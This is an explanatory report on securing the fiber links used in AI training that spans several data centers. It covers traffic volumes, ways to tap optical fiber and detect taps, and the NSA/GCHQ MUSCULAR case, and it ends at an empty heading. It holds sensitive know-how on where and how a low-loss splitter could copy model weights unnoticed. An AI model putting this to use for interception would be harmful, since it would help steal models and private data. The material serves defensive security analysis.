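# Network security of AI training that spans several data centers

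## What is multi-site training, and what crosses the links between sites?

In multi-site training, data centers at two or more locations train one AI model together in a single run. The sites exchange data over long-haul optical fiber throughout the run, often several times a minute. If they stopped sharing results, their copies of the model would diverge. Much of this traffic describes changes to the model, and some of it is the model itself. The fiber may belong to another company, and no developer can guard several hundred kilometers of it from end to end. Network security for these runs means preventing outsiders from reading, altering or stopping the traffic.

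Usually one company controls every site. In decentralized training, independent parties, not all of them trusted, supply computers that communicate over the open internet. *Agora* (2026) is one such scheme.

### A training step

A trained language model is in practice a very long list of numbers, its weights. Whoever copies the weights has the model. Training begins with random weights and improves them in small steps. In each step the computers run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted the text, and work out for every weight which way to change it, and how strongly, to make the error smaller. The resulting list, one number per weight, is the gradient. A rule called the optimizer, which keeps some memory of earlier gradients, then turns the gradient into an actual change of the weights, and the next step starts from there. The hypothetical future run in Epoch AI's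 *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* has about 1.8 million such steps, each just under five seconds long. (Epoch AI uses "decentralized" for any run split among distant sites, even if one company controls them all.)

Thousands of chips, mostly GPUs (the processors that do the bulk of AI computation), share the work of each training step. In the ordinary method, all of them must finish one step before any can start the next. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that every GPU processes a slice of the data, shares its result with all the others and updates the model at the same time as they do, so one slow connection leaves the other GPUs idle. Developers therefore long preferred to keep a training run inside one building.

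### Why developers join sites anyway

Electricity is the main reason to spread training across several sites. Epoch AI cites projections of training clusters that draw 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest power plant in the United States can produce. Grid operators take over 55 months to process a request to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more, and larger requests are even harder. Several sites of a few hundred megawatts each, in different grid regions, are easier to obtain than one very large site. Microsoft gives land and power as its reasons for building its second large training site in Georgia, far from the first in Wisconsin. Cooling is another limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*. *ScaleAcross* (Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2026) also mentions laws that require some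 data to stay within a country.

Epoch AI estimated that a 4,800 km fiber network joining 23 sites, with far more capacity than any undersea cable, would cost about $410 million, adding less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. Its analysts still expect companies to prefer one big campus wherever they can get enough power, because every added link can fail and a distributed run is harder to engineer. If they are right, developers will adopt multi-site training only when they can't get enough power at one campus, which will happen first for the largest runs.

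### Splitting the data

The simplest way to divide a run is data parallelism, in which each site holds the whole model and works on its own share of the batch. With two sites, each computes a gradient from its share and sends it across the link to the other. Both sites then average the two gradients and apply the same change to the same weights, so they end the step with identical models. Engineers call the exchange an all-reduce.

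NVIDIA's *Turbocharge LLM Training Across Long-Haul Data Center Networks* describes a three-stage exchange that sends only each site's total gradient over the long link, because sending every chip's gradient would be wasteful. First, the chips within a site add up their gradients so that each chip holds the site's total for one part of the gradient. Chips that hold the same part at different sites then combine their totals over the long link. Finally, each site shares the finished parts among its own chips.

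In an older arrangement, described by Inam and colleagues, the sites push their gradients to a central parameter server and pull updated weights back. If the server is at another site, the weights cross the link at every step, which matters a lot if theft is a concern.

A hypothetical reference run illustrates the volume of traffic. It uses data parallelism to train a model with one trillion weights across two sites, with 2 bytes per gradient value and one step every 10 seconds. At each step, each site sends the other one trillion gradient values, or 2 terabytes (TB). Epoch AI uses the same rule in its own calculation: traffic between neighboring sites equals the size of the model at 16 bits per value. Sending 2 TB (16 terabits) every 10 seconds takes an average of 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s) in each direction. In a day, the link carries 8,640 complete gradients each way, or about 17 petabytes.

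The operator must build more capacity than the average suggests, because a gradient is only complete near the end of a step and chips sit idle while they wait for the exchange. If the reference run allowed the exchange 5% of the step, the limit Epoch AI uses, the 2 TB would have to cross in half a second, at 32 Tb/s. Real systems reduce the required rate by sending the gradient in chunks while the rest of the computation continues, so the true requirement is somewhere between the average and 32 Tb/s.

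In 2025 NVIDIA reported using this method to train Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion weights, on 3,072 GPUs split equally between Oracle data centers in Chicago and in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. (NVIDIA also lists 375 machines of eight GPUs each, which makes 3,000 GPUs rather than 3,072.) A signal took 21 milliseconds (ms) to travel between the sites and back. The split run kept over 96% of the speed of the same number of GPUs at one site, and the share of the chips' theoretical capacity used for training fell only from 51% to 49%. By the rule above, at 2 bytes per value, each site would have sent about 680 gigabytes per step.

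NVIDIA published this result to promote its software, and it gives neither the capacity of the link nor the length of the test. But such good numbers would be hard to explain if distance were a fundamental obstacle. A delay of 21 ms is small compared with a step of several seconds. With enough bandwidth, ordinary lockstep training works over this kind of distance.

### Splitting the layers

A model is made of layers, each of which takes the output of the previous one as its input. In pipeline parallelism, the first site holds the early layers and the second site holds the late ones, so neither needs the whole model. The first site runs a small piece of the batch through its layers and sends the second site the intermediate results, which are one list of numbers for each token (a word or fragment of a word). The second site finishes the computation, measures the error and sends back lists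 of the same size, which the first site uses to work out how its own layers contributed to the error. Each site then computes the gradient for its own layers and keeps it. Gradients for the weights need to cross the link only if the run also uses data parallelism between the sites.

These messages cross once in each direction for every piece of the batch, many times within a step. Their volume depends on the number of tokens and the length of the list for each token, but not directly on the number of weights. Assuming 16,000 numbers per token at 2 bytes each, a batch of 63 million tokens, the largest that Epoch AI reports for the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, would send about 2 TB each way per step. This happens to equal the traffic in the reference run, but a different batch size or a narrower model would change it.

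It is less clear how well pipeline parallelism works over long links. *Performance of Small Language Model Pretraining on FABRIC* (2026) reports experiments with versions of GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards, on a research network with delays of tens of milliseconds between GPUs. Plans that combined pipeline parallelism with a division of the work inside layers were consistently the fastest, while data parallelism and similar techniques did better when a single machine could hold all the GPUs. NVIDIA recommends both data and pipeline parallelism between sites. It advises against using tensor parallelism over a long link, because that method splits the arithmetic inside each layer and so needs fast exchanges of data far more often. Large runs normally combine all of these methods and keep the one that communicates most often inside one building.

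### Exchanging less often

The third approach, low-communication training, lets each site work alone for a while. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site starts from the same weights θ and takes H ordinary steps on its own data, with its own optimizer. Site *i* now has slightly different weights θᵢ. It computes the difference

Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

and the sites average their differences over the link:

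Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

where M is the number of sites. A second, "outer" optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and applies it to the old θ. The result is the shared starting point for the next H steps. As Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, recount, the outer optimizer carries momentum from one round to the next, and this gives a much better model than plain averaging of the sites' weights.

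A difference has one value per weight, like a gradient, so each exchange is as large as before, but there are fewer exchanges. If the reference run takes 100 local steps between exchanges, each site sends 2 TB every 1,000 seconds, or 16 gigabits per second (Gb/s) on average, a hundredth of the earlier rate. Exchanging less often does not by itself lower the peak rate, because all 2 TB still have to be sent at once. A variant called Streaming DiLoCo lowers the peak by splitting the model into fragments and synchronizing them in turn while training continues.

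Compression can reduce the traffic further. *GeoMesh* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the sign of each value in the difference, along with one average magnitude for each block of weights. This makes the exchange nearly 32 times smaller than it would be at the usual 4 bytes per value. Applied to the reference run with 100 local steps, it would leave about 1 Gb/s, the speed of a good household fiber connection. *GeoMesh* tested small models in one data center, where software imitated the slow links, so the method may not work as well for a model with a trillion weights.

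In Decoupled DiLoCo, the version that Douillard and colleagues built at Google, groups of chips called learners no longer wait for one another. A central program, the syncer, collects fragments from whichever learners are ready, merges them and sends the updated fragments back. These fragments are pieces of the weights, whereas the original method sent differences. In their experiments the model has 24 fragments and each is exchanged once every 24 steps, so the whole model passes between learner and syncer within 24 steps. Whether it also passes between sites depends on where the operator puts the syncer, whose several parts also exchange results with one another, so the layout of the software can matter as much for security as the choice of method.

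These methods are only slightly beyond the research stage. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, and finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. That speedup is plausible because sending one gradient for such a model, at 2 bytes per value, takes between 38 and 96 seconds at those link speeds.

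It is still unclear how much model quality suffers when sites go a long time between exchanges. Douillard and colleagues at Google matched ordinary training on standard tests with models of up to 9 billion weights. Their runs with millions of chips were simulations of hardware failure, carried out on roughly a thousand real chips. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a worse outcome from three supercomputers of different kinds. With 1,000 local steps between exchanges, communication took only 6% of the time, but the model reached a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 34.7, against 28.2 for training at one site. Google's result is probably the better guide to what a well-funded developer can achieve, because the other study trained a single small model in a rougher environment. Both studies used models far smaller than frontier models, the most capable of their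 day.

### When whole copies travel

Some transfers routinely carry the complete weights. One example is the transfer of a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state from which training can resume after a failure. A developer who wants a run to survive the loss of a site has to keep a copy at another site, and a site that joins late or returns after a long outage needs a current copy before it can contribute. In the system that Douillard and colleagues describe, a learner that has been away gets the current state from another learner, and they use the same procedure to add spare chips during a run.

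In the reference run, the weights take up 2 TB at 2 bytes each. AdamW, a common optimizer, stores two more numbers per weight, which add 8 TB at 4 bytes each. A thief doesn't need the optimizer's numbers to use the model. At the run's average rate, the weights would cross the link in 10 seconds, and someone who recorded that traffic and could read it would have the entire model as it stood at that moment.

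The other case is reinforcement learning, which developers apply after the first, text-predicting phase of training. The model produces many attempts at a task (samples), a program or another model scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The samples can come from sites far from the trainer. Epoch AI expects this kind of work to take up much of the computing power of future runs, and notes that it is easier to spread out than the first phase. But the sites that generate samples need a reasonably recent model, so the trainer must keep sending them new weights. Sending the reference model's full weights every ten minutes, at 2 bytes per weight, would require about 27 Gb/s to each generating site. The ten-minute interval is an assumption; developers can choose a longer one if they accept samples from a slightly outdated model. The link carries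 far less traffic than data parallelism does, but it is still sensitive because the weights the trainer sends out are the finished product or something close to it.

### What is known about frontier runs

Microsoft has described its infrastructure for multi-site training in more detail than most companies. Its Fairwater data centers, the first in Wisconsin and the second near Atlanta, each hold a single large cluster of GPUs. A dedicated wide-area network, which Microsoft calls the AI WAN, connects them to each other and to older sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* reports over 120,000 new fiber miles in one year. According to Microsoft's other account, the company laid some of the cables new and repurposed others that it had acquired years before. Microsoft's Scott Guthrie put the network's capacity at up to 400 Tb/s in 2025, according to *Multicluster training*, a page of notes on Glenn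 Lockwood's website. That is 250 times the average rate of the reference run. Microsoft says it intends the sites to train models as one system, but it names no model that they have trained together. When the Atlanta site opened, Russinovich said of the need to train across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet".

There is less evidence about particular models. The strongest is for an old one, the first Gemini, which Google stated it trained across multiple sites, in lockstep, with data parallelism between groups of 4,096 chips. *Multicluster training* collects Google's statements and also records OpenAI's confirmation that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5, which is a weaker claim because two clusters can be on the same campus. Epoch AI reports that Google split Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, but Epoch AI estimated the number of buildings and their likely location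 from the amount of computation. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), who are well-informed industry analysts but don't speak for the companies, wrote in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already carrying out plans to train across campuses.

In 2026 the evidence is mostly about equipment. Google Cloud advertises a network called Virgo that can extend across several data centers. Internet2, the American research network, has completed a 57.6 Tb/s connection between two AI research data centers 300 km apart, and the cloud company WhiteFiber has joined two GPU clusters 52 miles apart, as StorageReview reports. Tom's Hardware calls such connections "(almost) here". None of these accounts identifies a 2026 frontier model trained across distant sites. This is weak evidence that no such training occurred, because developers have become secretive about their methods;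 Patel and colleagues observed as early as 2024 that publication on fault-tolerant training had effectively stopped. It is reasonable to infer from what the companies have built that some current frontier runs span distant sites, but these accounts do not confirm it.

### The route between two sites

Traffic between the sites travels as light through optical fiber. At the sending site, a transponder turns electrical data into light of one color, or wavelength, and a multiplexer combines many wavelengths onto one strand of fiber. Strands come in pairs, one for each direction. Epoch AI assumes 64 wavelengths of 800 Gb/s each, or about 51 Tb/s per pair, and Patel and colleagues put typical installations at 20 to 60 Tb/s. A single pair could therefore carry all of the reference run's synchronization traffic, even in bursts of 32 Tb/s.

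Light weakens as it travels through fiber, so an amplifier strengthens it every 60 to 100 km, usually in a small unattended building called an amplifier hut. Amplifiers boost the light directly, but routes of thousands of kilometers also need regeneration sites, where equipment converts the signal into electronic form and retransmits it. A route may also have junctions where an operator can remotely add or remove wavelengths. If the route crosses a sea, it passes through a landing station at each end of the crossing, a building where the undersea cable meets the network on land. Some developers build these routes themselves, while others lease dark fiber, which is fiber installed without transmission equipment, and add their own.

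The fiber route between two sites is often longer than the straight-line distance. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so a round trip over the 1,000 km between Chicago and Ashburn should take 10 ms. NVIDIA measured 21 ms. Equipment may account for some of the difference, but the delay would also fit a cable about 2,100 km long, with perhaps 20 to 35 amplifier huts along it.

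A link between sites should have three security properties. Confidentiality means that only the intended sites can read the traffic, so a stranger in one of those huts learns nothing about the weights. Integrity means that each site receives exactly what the other sent, or at least detects any change. Without it, a forged gradient would enter both copies of the model at the next step. Availability means that the traffic arrives in time to be useful. If the link fails during a lockstep run like the reference run, both sites are left waiting within 10 seconds.

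## How can states intercept optical fiber?

To read the traffic between two sites, an outsider must first capture some of the light that carries it. Every part of the beam carries the whole signal, so the outsider can divert a small share and let the rest continue to its destination. A state can divert the light inside the building of a carrier (a company that runs long-distance networks), at a cable landing station, at an amplifier hut or splice point along the route, or on the cable itself. In the best-documented cases, intelligence agencies intercepted traffic inside buildings with a telecommunications company's help.

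### How a tap copies light

The standard tool is an optical splitter, a passive glass device with one fiber going in and two coming out. Splitters are ordinary equipment that operators use to serve many homes from a single fiber. *Jewel Excerpts of Record Vol. 6* (2019), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, includes a declaration by the computer scientist Matt Blaze for people who sued the US National Security Agency (NSA). Blaze explains that a splitter used for surveillance copies all the traffic on a link to a third point without disturbing the traffic between the original two. Whoever installs the splitter has to disconnect the fiber briefly.

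A tapper can also draw light through the side of an unbroken fiber. Light travels along the fiber's central core, and bending the fiber lets some of it escape. In evanescent coupling, a second piece of glass close to the core picks up the part of the light that extends slightly beyond the core. Adhikari and Nötzel (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Eavesdropper Detection in Optical Fiber via Stimulated Brillouin Scattering*, note that both techniques disturb the link very little.

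A tap doesn't need much light. Engineers measure loss in decibels (dB), a scale on which 10 dB is a factor of ten and 20 dB a factor of a hundred. Ordinary fiber loses about 0.2 dB per kilometer. An even splitter takes half the light, which adds 3 dB of loss to the link, as much as 15 km of extra fiber. A tap that takes 1% adds only 0.04 dB, as much as 220 m of fiber. The tapper's copy is 20 dB weaker than the original, but light that has traveled 100 km is equally weakened, and operators routinely amplify it. A tap just after an amplifier can therefore get a usable copy from 1% of the light.

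### Where a state can tap

A state can tap fiber inside a carrier's building, where fibers from many routes end at labeled panels. A technician can add a splitter to copy the signal during scheduled maintenance, and the building has power, cooling and lines to carry the copied data out. The state needs either the carrier's consent or an employee who will do the work secretly. The landing station where an undersea cable comes ashore has the same advantages, and all of the cable's traffic passes through it.

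The unattended amplifier huts along a route are easier to enter without the carrier's knowledge. Splice points, where crews join two lengths of cable in a manhole or roadside box, also give access to the individual fibers. But an intruder's equipment needs power and a hiding place, and a maintenance crew may find it.

The cable itself is the least convenient place to intercept traffic. A buried cable can hold hundreds of fibers, and the tapper has to dig it up, open it and find the right fiber without breaking any. Tapping a cable on the seabed also requires a specialized ship or submarine, and the cable carries several thousand volts to power its amplifiers.

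A tapper outside the carrier's buildings must also get the data out. The reference run sends 17 petabytes a day in each direction, far too much to carry away from a hut in a field unless the tapper has a fast connection there. Recording short stretches is more practical. If a checkpoint crosses the link, its 2 TB of weights fit on one disk, but the tapper must be recording at the time.

| Place | Access needed | Cost to a state | Main risk of discovery |
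|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier's building | Carrier's consent or an insider | Low | An employee talks |
| Landing station | Consent of the station's operator or an insider | Low for the amount of traffic | An employee talks |
| Amplifier hut or splice point | Break-in or a bribed maintenance worker | Moderate | A crew finds the equipment |
| Cable on land | Digging and opening the cable | Moderate to high | Witnesses, vibration sensors, a broken fiber |
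| Cable on the seabed | Specialized submarine or ship | Very high | A fault during the work, or a leak |

The costs in the table are rough judgments, because the public record gives budgets for whole programs and not prices for single taps.

### The documented cases

Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, revealed the best-known splitter in 2006. According to his statement, reprinted in CorpWatch's *US: AT&T Whistle-Blower's Evidence*, high-speed fiber circuits entered a building at 611 Folsom Street in San Francisco on the eighth floor and ran down to AT&T's internet routers on the seventh. A special cabinet sent a copy of the traffic by cable to a secret room, 641A, on the sixth floor. The room began operating in 2003 and held a machine designed to analyze internet traffic at very high speed.

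Blaze thought the design made sense for bulk interception. Searching for particular messages inside the carrier's routers would have required large changes to the network and might have slowed it down. With a splitter, the carrier's equipment could keep running as before while someone else did the filtering in another room.

The evidence for the splitter is stronger than for what happened in the secret room. Klein had worked with the splitter, and AT&T's director of asset protection confirmed that the company documents Klein supplied were authentic. But Klein had never worked inside the room, and in April 2019 a federal court in California found that he could not establish its "content, function, or purpose" from his own knowledge. The court never decided whether the surveillance had taken place as he described. According to Georgetown Law's *Jewel v. NSA* (2019), it dismissed the case under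 the state secrets privilege, after finding that even a ruling on whether the plaintiffs could sue might endanger national security.

Through a program called Tempora, the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ intercepted cable traffic at landing stations. The Guardian revealed the program in June 2013, using documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Security Affairs' *Operation Tempora, massive tapping program conducted by Britain’s GCHQ* quotes the newspaper's account of "intercept probes" that GCHQ attached to transatlantic cables where they reach the British coast, and says the Guardian also reported secret agreements with commercial companies. GCHQ could store large volumes of the data for up to 30 days, according to Morris (2013) in The Independent.

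Under its Tempora program, GCHQ had tapped more than 200 cables, most with a capacity of 10 Gb/s, and could process about 46 at once, according to ISPreview's *GCHQ UK Caught Snooping on International Fibre Optic Connections* (2013). Forty-six full 10 Gb/s cables would carry 460 Gb/s, less than a third of what the reference run sends in one direction. A state could probably process more today, because GCHQ was already planning to tap cables of 100 Gb/s and more, and network equipment has become much faster since. Tempora also had to search the communications of millions of people for a few targets, whereas a state that tapped a fiber pair used only for training would not have to sort the traffic.

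The NSA's STORMBREW program relied on a "key corporate partner" with access to international cables, routers and switches. In 2015, ProPublica and The New York Times identified the partner as Verizon. The company selected the traffic most likely to contain foreign communications, and the NSA then briefly copied this traffic and searched it for its targets' phone numbers, internet addresses and other identifiers. According to leaked documents, all the collection took place inside the United States, in at least seven states, and the program's budget for fiscal year 2013 was $46 million. A larger program, FAIRVIEW, used AT&T's facilities. It cost $189 million in 2011, and by 2010 it had given the NSA access to nine cable landing points and eight places where carriers exchange traffic.

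These budgets are small compared with the cost of a large training cluster, and each program covered many links. A state that already has such an arrangement with a carrier could presumably tap one more fiber pair for much less. In the MUSCULAR program, the NSA and GCHQ also tapped the private links between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's.

### Taps on the seabed

There is much less evidence that states tap fiber on the seabed. Accounts of submarine tapping often cite Operation Ivy Bells, in which American divers attached a recorder to a Soviet naval cable in the Sea of Okhotsk in the 1970s. That cable was copper, and the current in it produced a magnetic field that the recorder could pick up without piercing the cable. Light in a glass fiber produces no comparable field, so a tapper would have to open the cable and reach the fibers. Ivy Bells shows that a state was willing to tap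 a cable at sea, but its method would not work on fiber.

In 2005 the Associated Press reported, citing intelligence experts, that the US Navy had equipped the submarine USS Jimmy Carter to tap undersea fiber. The Navy has not confirmed this. The claim is plausible, since a state with suitable submarines could bring the cable into a dry chamber and work on it there, but it concerns only capability. Tempora suggests that a state with friendly landing stations has little reason to tap cables at sea. A state without them has more reason, and the seabed may be its best option for a cable that lands only in hostile countries.

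### Turning the light back into data

The tapper still has to decode the light. Older systems switched it on and off, so a simple detector could recover the data. Fast modern links use coherent transmission, which encodes data in both the strength of the light wave and its phase (the timing of its peaks). They do this separately in each of two polarizations, the directions in which the wave vibrates. A simple detector measures only brightness, so it loses most of this information. A coherent receiver recovers the phase by mixing the incoming light with light from its own laser, and a chip then corrects the distortions the fiber added.

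A tapper's receiver must match the sender's signal format and error-correcting code. Manufacturers often keep their fastest formats proprietary, so the tapper may need the same model of transponder that the developer uses. Capturing all the traffic would require one receiver for each wavelength. At 800 Gb/s per wavelength, the reference run needs two wavelengths in each direction for its average rate and 40 for bursts of 32 Tb/s.

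This is a serious obstacle for an amateur or a small criminal group, but a state can buy the same transponders through a front company or get them from a cooperating carrier. The signal format contains no secret key, so anyone with the right equipment can decode it. Only encryption prevents that, because a tap on an encrypted link yields ciphertext, the scrambled form of the data.

### How operators look for taps

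The simplest check for a tap is to measure how much light arrives. A sudden loss of 3 dB is obvious, but a loss of 0.04 dB is not, because temperature changes, aging equipment and slightly dirty connectors cause variations at least as large.

Reflectometry can show where the loss occurs. An instrument sends a pulse into the fiber and times the faint light that the glass scatters back. Light from a point 10 km away returns after about 100 microseconds, and a bend, splice or splitter appears as a step in the returning signal. Amplifiers usually block light traveling backward, so a long route needs either an instrument for each span between amplifiers or extra equipment that lets the returning light bypass them.

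A more sensitive version, phase-sensitive reflectometry, detects vibration along the fiber. *Real-Time Diverse Fiber Sensing Multi-Event Detection using Phase OTDR Measurements* (2025) describes a system that detects, locates and classifies several disturbances at once. It was tested on a small testbed with fiber that simulated buried and overhead cable. Such a system could warn an operator that someone is digging near the cable. It is less useful for detecting a tap that is already in place and doesn't move.

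Another approach uses Brillouin scattering, in which two beams traveling in opposite directions interact with sound waves in the glass. The interaction depends on local temperature and strain, so an operator can examine the fiber one short segment at a time. Adhikari and Nötzel calculated how faint a tap this could find. If ρ is the share of the light that the tap takes, the number of probe pulses needed to detect it, k, is roughly

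k ≈ K / ρ²

where K depends on the fiber's loss, the energy of the probe and the chance of a miss that the operator accepts. A 1% tap therefore takes a hundred times as many pulses to find as a 10% tap. The search also takes a hundred times as long, so in their model the tapper can steal a hundred times as much data before the alarm. The model assumes that the tapper can read the link at full speed however faint the copy is. In reality noise would eventually make a very faint copy unreadable, which limits how far a tapper can exploit this.

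*Quantum Information-Theoretic Analysis of Optical Fiber Sensing via Stimulated Brillouin Scattering* (2026) adds that a purely passive tap weakens the light but introduces no excess noise, so the operator has one fewer sign to look for. In its model, when the probe light is weak, counting single photons comes close to the best precision that physics allows. Both analyses are theoretical, and the second uses an example fiber of 100 half-meter segments, or 50 m in total, which is much shorter than a 1,000 km route.

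Polarization sensing is cheaper to deploy because coherent receivers already track polarization to decode the data. Bending or touching a fiber changes the polarization of the light inside it. According to *Impact of Terminal Noise on Polarization Rotation Vector for Sensing Applications* (2026), existing transponders can use such changes to detect earthquakes and ocean movements over more than 9,000 km. But temperature changes, vibration and random drift also alter the polarization and can hide the event the operator is looking for.

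Sadighi, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Autoencoder Domain Adaptation for Cross-System Generalization in ML-Based SOP Monitoring*, tested whether software could detect taps from the polarization of the light in a fiber. They recorded the polarization on a 21 km dark fiber and a 63 km ring in Dublin that carried live traffic, with each fiber at rest, gently bent, and tapped with optical couplers. The software then sorted quarter-second stretches of the recordings into these three classes. When its training data included the link being tested, it was right about 85% of the time on the dark fiber and 98% on the live ring.

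Detection was much harder on an unfamiliar link. An ordinary neural network trained on one link scored 12% or 23% on the other, depending on the direction, which is worse than guessing among three classes. The team raised these scores to 95% and 74% with a method that first learned common patterns from recordings of both links. An operator using this method would therefore need recordings from its own route, including recordings of taps. In the harder direction, the software still mistook 52% of the gentle bends for taps.

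Even the 95% result would be hard to use as an alarm. The software misjudged 2.4% of the stretches of time in which nobody touched the fiber. At four stretches per second, that is about 8,000 false alarms a day, though an operator could reduce the number by waiting for several suspicious stretches in a row.

More importantly, these tests detect someone handling the fiber. Sadighi and colleagues attribute the tap's polarization signature to the stress of bending. For the live ring, they removed the quiet intervals between disturbances, which left 644 of the 4,800 stretches recorded during tapping. The results are encouraging for an operator who hopes to catch a tapper at work, but they provide little evidence that the operator could detect a splitter that someone installed last year and has not touched since.

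### When the carrier has agreed to the tap

All these methods detect changes from the link's normal state. A carrier that cooperates, willingly or because the law compels it, can make the change look normal. It can install the splitter during announced maintenance and record the extra loss as a new connector. If it installs the splitter before the customer's first measurement, the loss becomes part of the baseline. The carrier may also own the monitoring equipment, in which case it receives any alarm the tap triggers.

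A developer's ability to detect a splitter on the fiber depends on what it leases. A developer that rents only a wavelength connects to the carrier's equipment at both ends, so it can't measure the fiber in between, and the carrier can amplify the light to make up for what the splitter diverts. A developer that leases dark fiber can measure every span before it accepts the route and ask the carrier to explain an unexpected 3 dB loss, but a tap that diverts only 1% of the light would still look like a slightly dirty connector.

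## What happened when the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centers were tapped?

On October 30, 2013, the Washington Post revealed MUSCULAR, a program in which the NSA and GCHQ tapped the private links between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's. Google said it had not known about the tap. MUSCULAR is probably the closest public precedent for a tap on a multi-site training link, because both companies guarded their buildings well but sent sensitive data between those buildings over fiber that other companies ran.

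### Who ran the tap, and how much it took

The NSA classed MUSCULAR as a "second party" access, meaning that it came through a close ally. *The Cryptologic Provider of Intelligence from Global High-Capacity Telecommunications Systems* (2013), an NSA slide deck from 2010 that the Post later published, dates the start of operations to July 2009 and places the access in the United Kingdom. NSA and GCHQ staff together chose what to look for, and GCHQ was due to take over the equipment completely. At first the machines could take in 10 gigabits, presumably per second. An upgrade in May 2010 raised this to 20, the capacity of two of the many cables that GCHQ tapped under Tempora.

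The agencies got in at a cable or switch that relayed the traffic through a telecommunications provider the Post did not name, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google 'outraged' by NSA targeting of international data centers*. According to a PBS interview, even people who had studied the documents did not know exactly where or how the agencies got in.

In the 30 days to January 9, 2013, the program sent back 181,280,466 new records, or about six million a day, according to the Post's report as quoted by Iowa Public Radio. Some were metadata, such as who had emailed whom and when, and others were text, audio or video. The total is not a count of people or accounts. The Post could not learn how many of the records concerned US residents or how many the NSA kept.

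### Why the traffic was readable

When someone opened Gmail in 2013, the browser and a Google server used SSL to agree on a secret key and encrypt what they sent each other. A spy on the line between them would have captured only ciphertext. The encrypted connection ended at a front-end server on the edge of Google's network, which had to decrypt each request to act on it. From there the contents moved through Google's network as plaintext, or readable data.

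Google and Yahoo constantly synchronized plaintext data among sites on several continents, partly over fiber leased from carriers. Anyone who tapped that fiber could read data that a tap on the user's side would have missed.

An NSA slide titled "Google Cloud Exploitation" illustrated this with a hand-drawn sketch of two clouds, one for the public internet and one for Google's internal network. At the front-end server between them, someone had written that SSL was "added and removed here!" and drawn a smiley face. Two engineers with close ties to Google swore when they saw it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo* (2013). The sketch meant that the NSA could avoid the encryption, without breaking SSL or taking over the server, if it collected the traffic inside Google's network. The tap itself may have been far from the server, because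 the sketch marks only where the encryption ended.

Google's and Yahoo's data centers had full-time guards, heat sensors and iris scanners, but data on the fiber between them was unencrypted. Three people who knew the companies' systems confirmed the lack of encryption to the New York Times reporters Perlroth and Markoff, in *NSA may have tapped data on cables*. Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School told the reporters that people had worried so much about the government's front-door access to the companies that they assumed it was not also using a back door.

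### Decoding the companies' own formats

Plaintext was still not easy to use, because servers inside one company exchange data in formats that its engineers devised for their own software, which look nothing like web pages or emails. The NSA's *SSO Collection Optimization* (2013) includes a screenshot of an intercepted exchange in which one Google server proved its identity to another. The analyst's viewing program classed the exchange as binary data and could not display it properly. The legible fragments include the name of a component of Bigtable, Google's internal database system.

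Yahoo's traffic took more work. In July 2012 the company began moving entire email accounts in a proprietary format called Narchive. The NSA had to write custom demultiplexers, programs that separate a mixed stream into its parts, according to internal staff notes from February 2013 published by the American Civil Liberties Union (NSA, 2013). The staff did not know why Yahoo was moving the accounts and could not predict which one would move next. But within about seven months they could read the format well enough to sort some 10,000 messages by age.

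By then the NSA wanted less Narchive data, which made up 15 of the 60 gigabytes that MUSCULAR sent each day to PINWALE, an NSA database of intercepted internet content. By the agency's count, 59% of the messages were more than 180 days old. Analysts complained that the old mail was "diluting" their work, and the staff proposed to stop forwarding much of it. The NSA's optimization slides also list filters for Bigtable and Google's advertising system under the heading "defeat", the agency's word for rules that discard unwanted traffic, so the NSA had learned to recognize some of Google's internal formats partly to discard them.

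These formats are also the best evidence that the tap was real. According to the PBS interview, the agencies held data in forms that Google and Yahoo used only on their private networks, so a tap on the public internet could not have captured it. A spy inside a data center might have captured it, but the NSA's 2010 slides list MUSCULAR's parent program under cable collection, and the Narchive notes name MUSCULAR's access point as the only source of that mail.

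### The NSA's reply and the law

General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, was speaking at a public event in Washington when the story appeared. An interviewer who had not read it asked him whether the agency had broken into the companies' databases. Alexander said this had never happened and that the NSA had no access to Google's or Yahoo's servers. According to PBS, he also said the NSA had to go through a court process. As Reason pointed out, the Post had described interception on the circuits between data centers, so Alexander was denying something the Post had not reported.

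In a written statement, the NSA denied collecting vast quantities of Americans' data in this way. It also denied using a presidential order to get around the limits in US surveillance law. Techdirt's *NSA Issues Non-Denial Denial Of Infiltrating Google & Yahoo's Networks* called this a non-denial. That seems fair about the tap itself, since the quoted parts of the statement dispute the purpose and scale of the collection but do not address whether it took place. GCHQ declined to comment.

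Where the NSA collected data determined who supervised the collection. Inside the United States, the agency already obtained Google and Yahoo users' data through PRISM, a program based on court orders. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court oversees that kind of collection, but it did not oversee what the NSA collected abroad. The screenshot of Google's server traffic is marked E.O. 12333, the presidential order that governs much of US intelligence work overseas. Because the companies copied data between continents, an American's email could pass through a British cable and come under the order's looser rules.

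The marking identifies the legal authority that the NSA claimed, but it does not prove that the agency went abroad to escape the court. One passage in the NSA's Narchive notes suggests that it did not. NSA staff observed that a request under the surveillance act would retrieve the same old mail on demand, which was one of their reasons for wanting less of it from the tap. But that argument applies only to people the NSA had already targeted, and a bulk tap also collects everyone else's mail.

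### Whose fiber was it?

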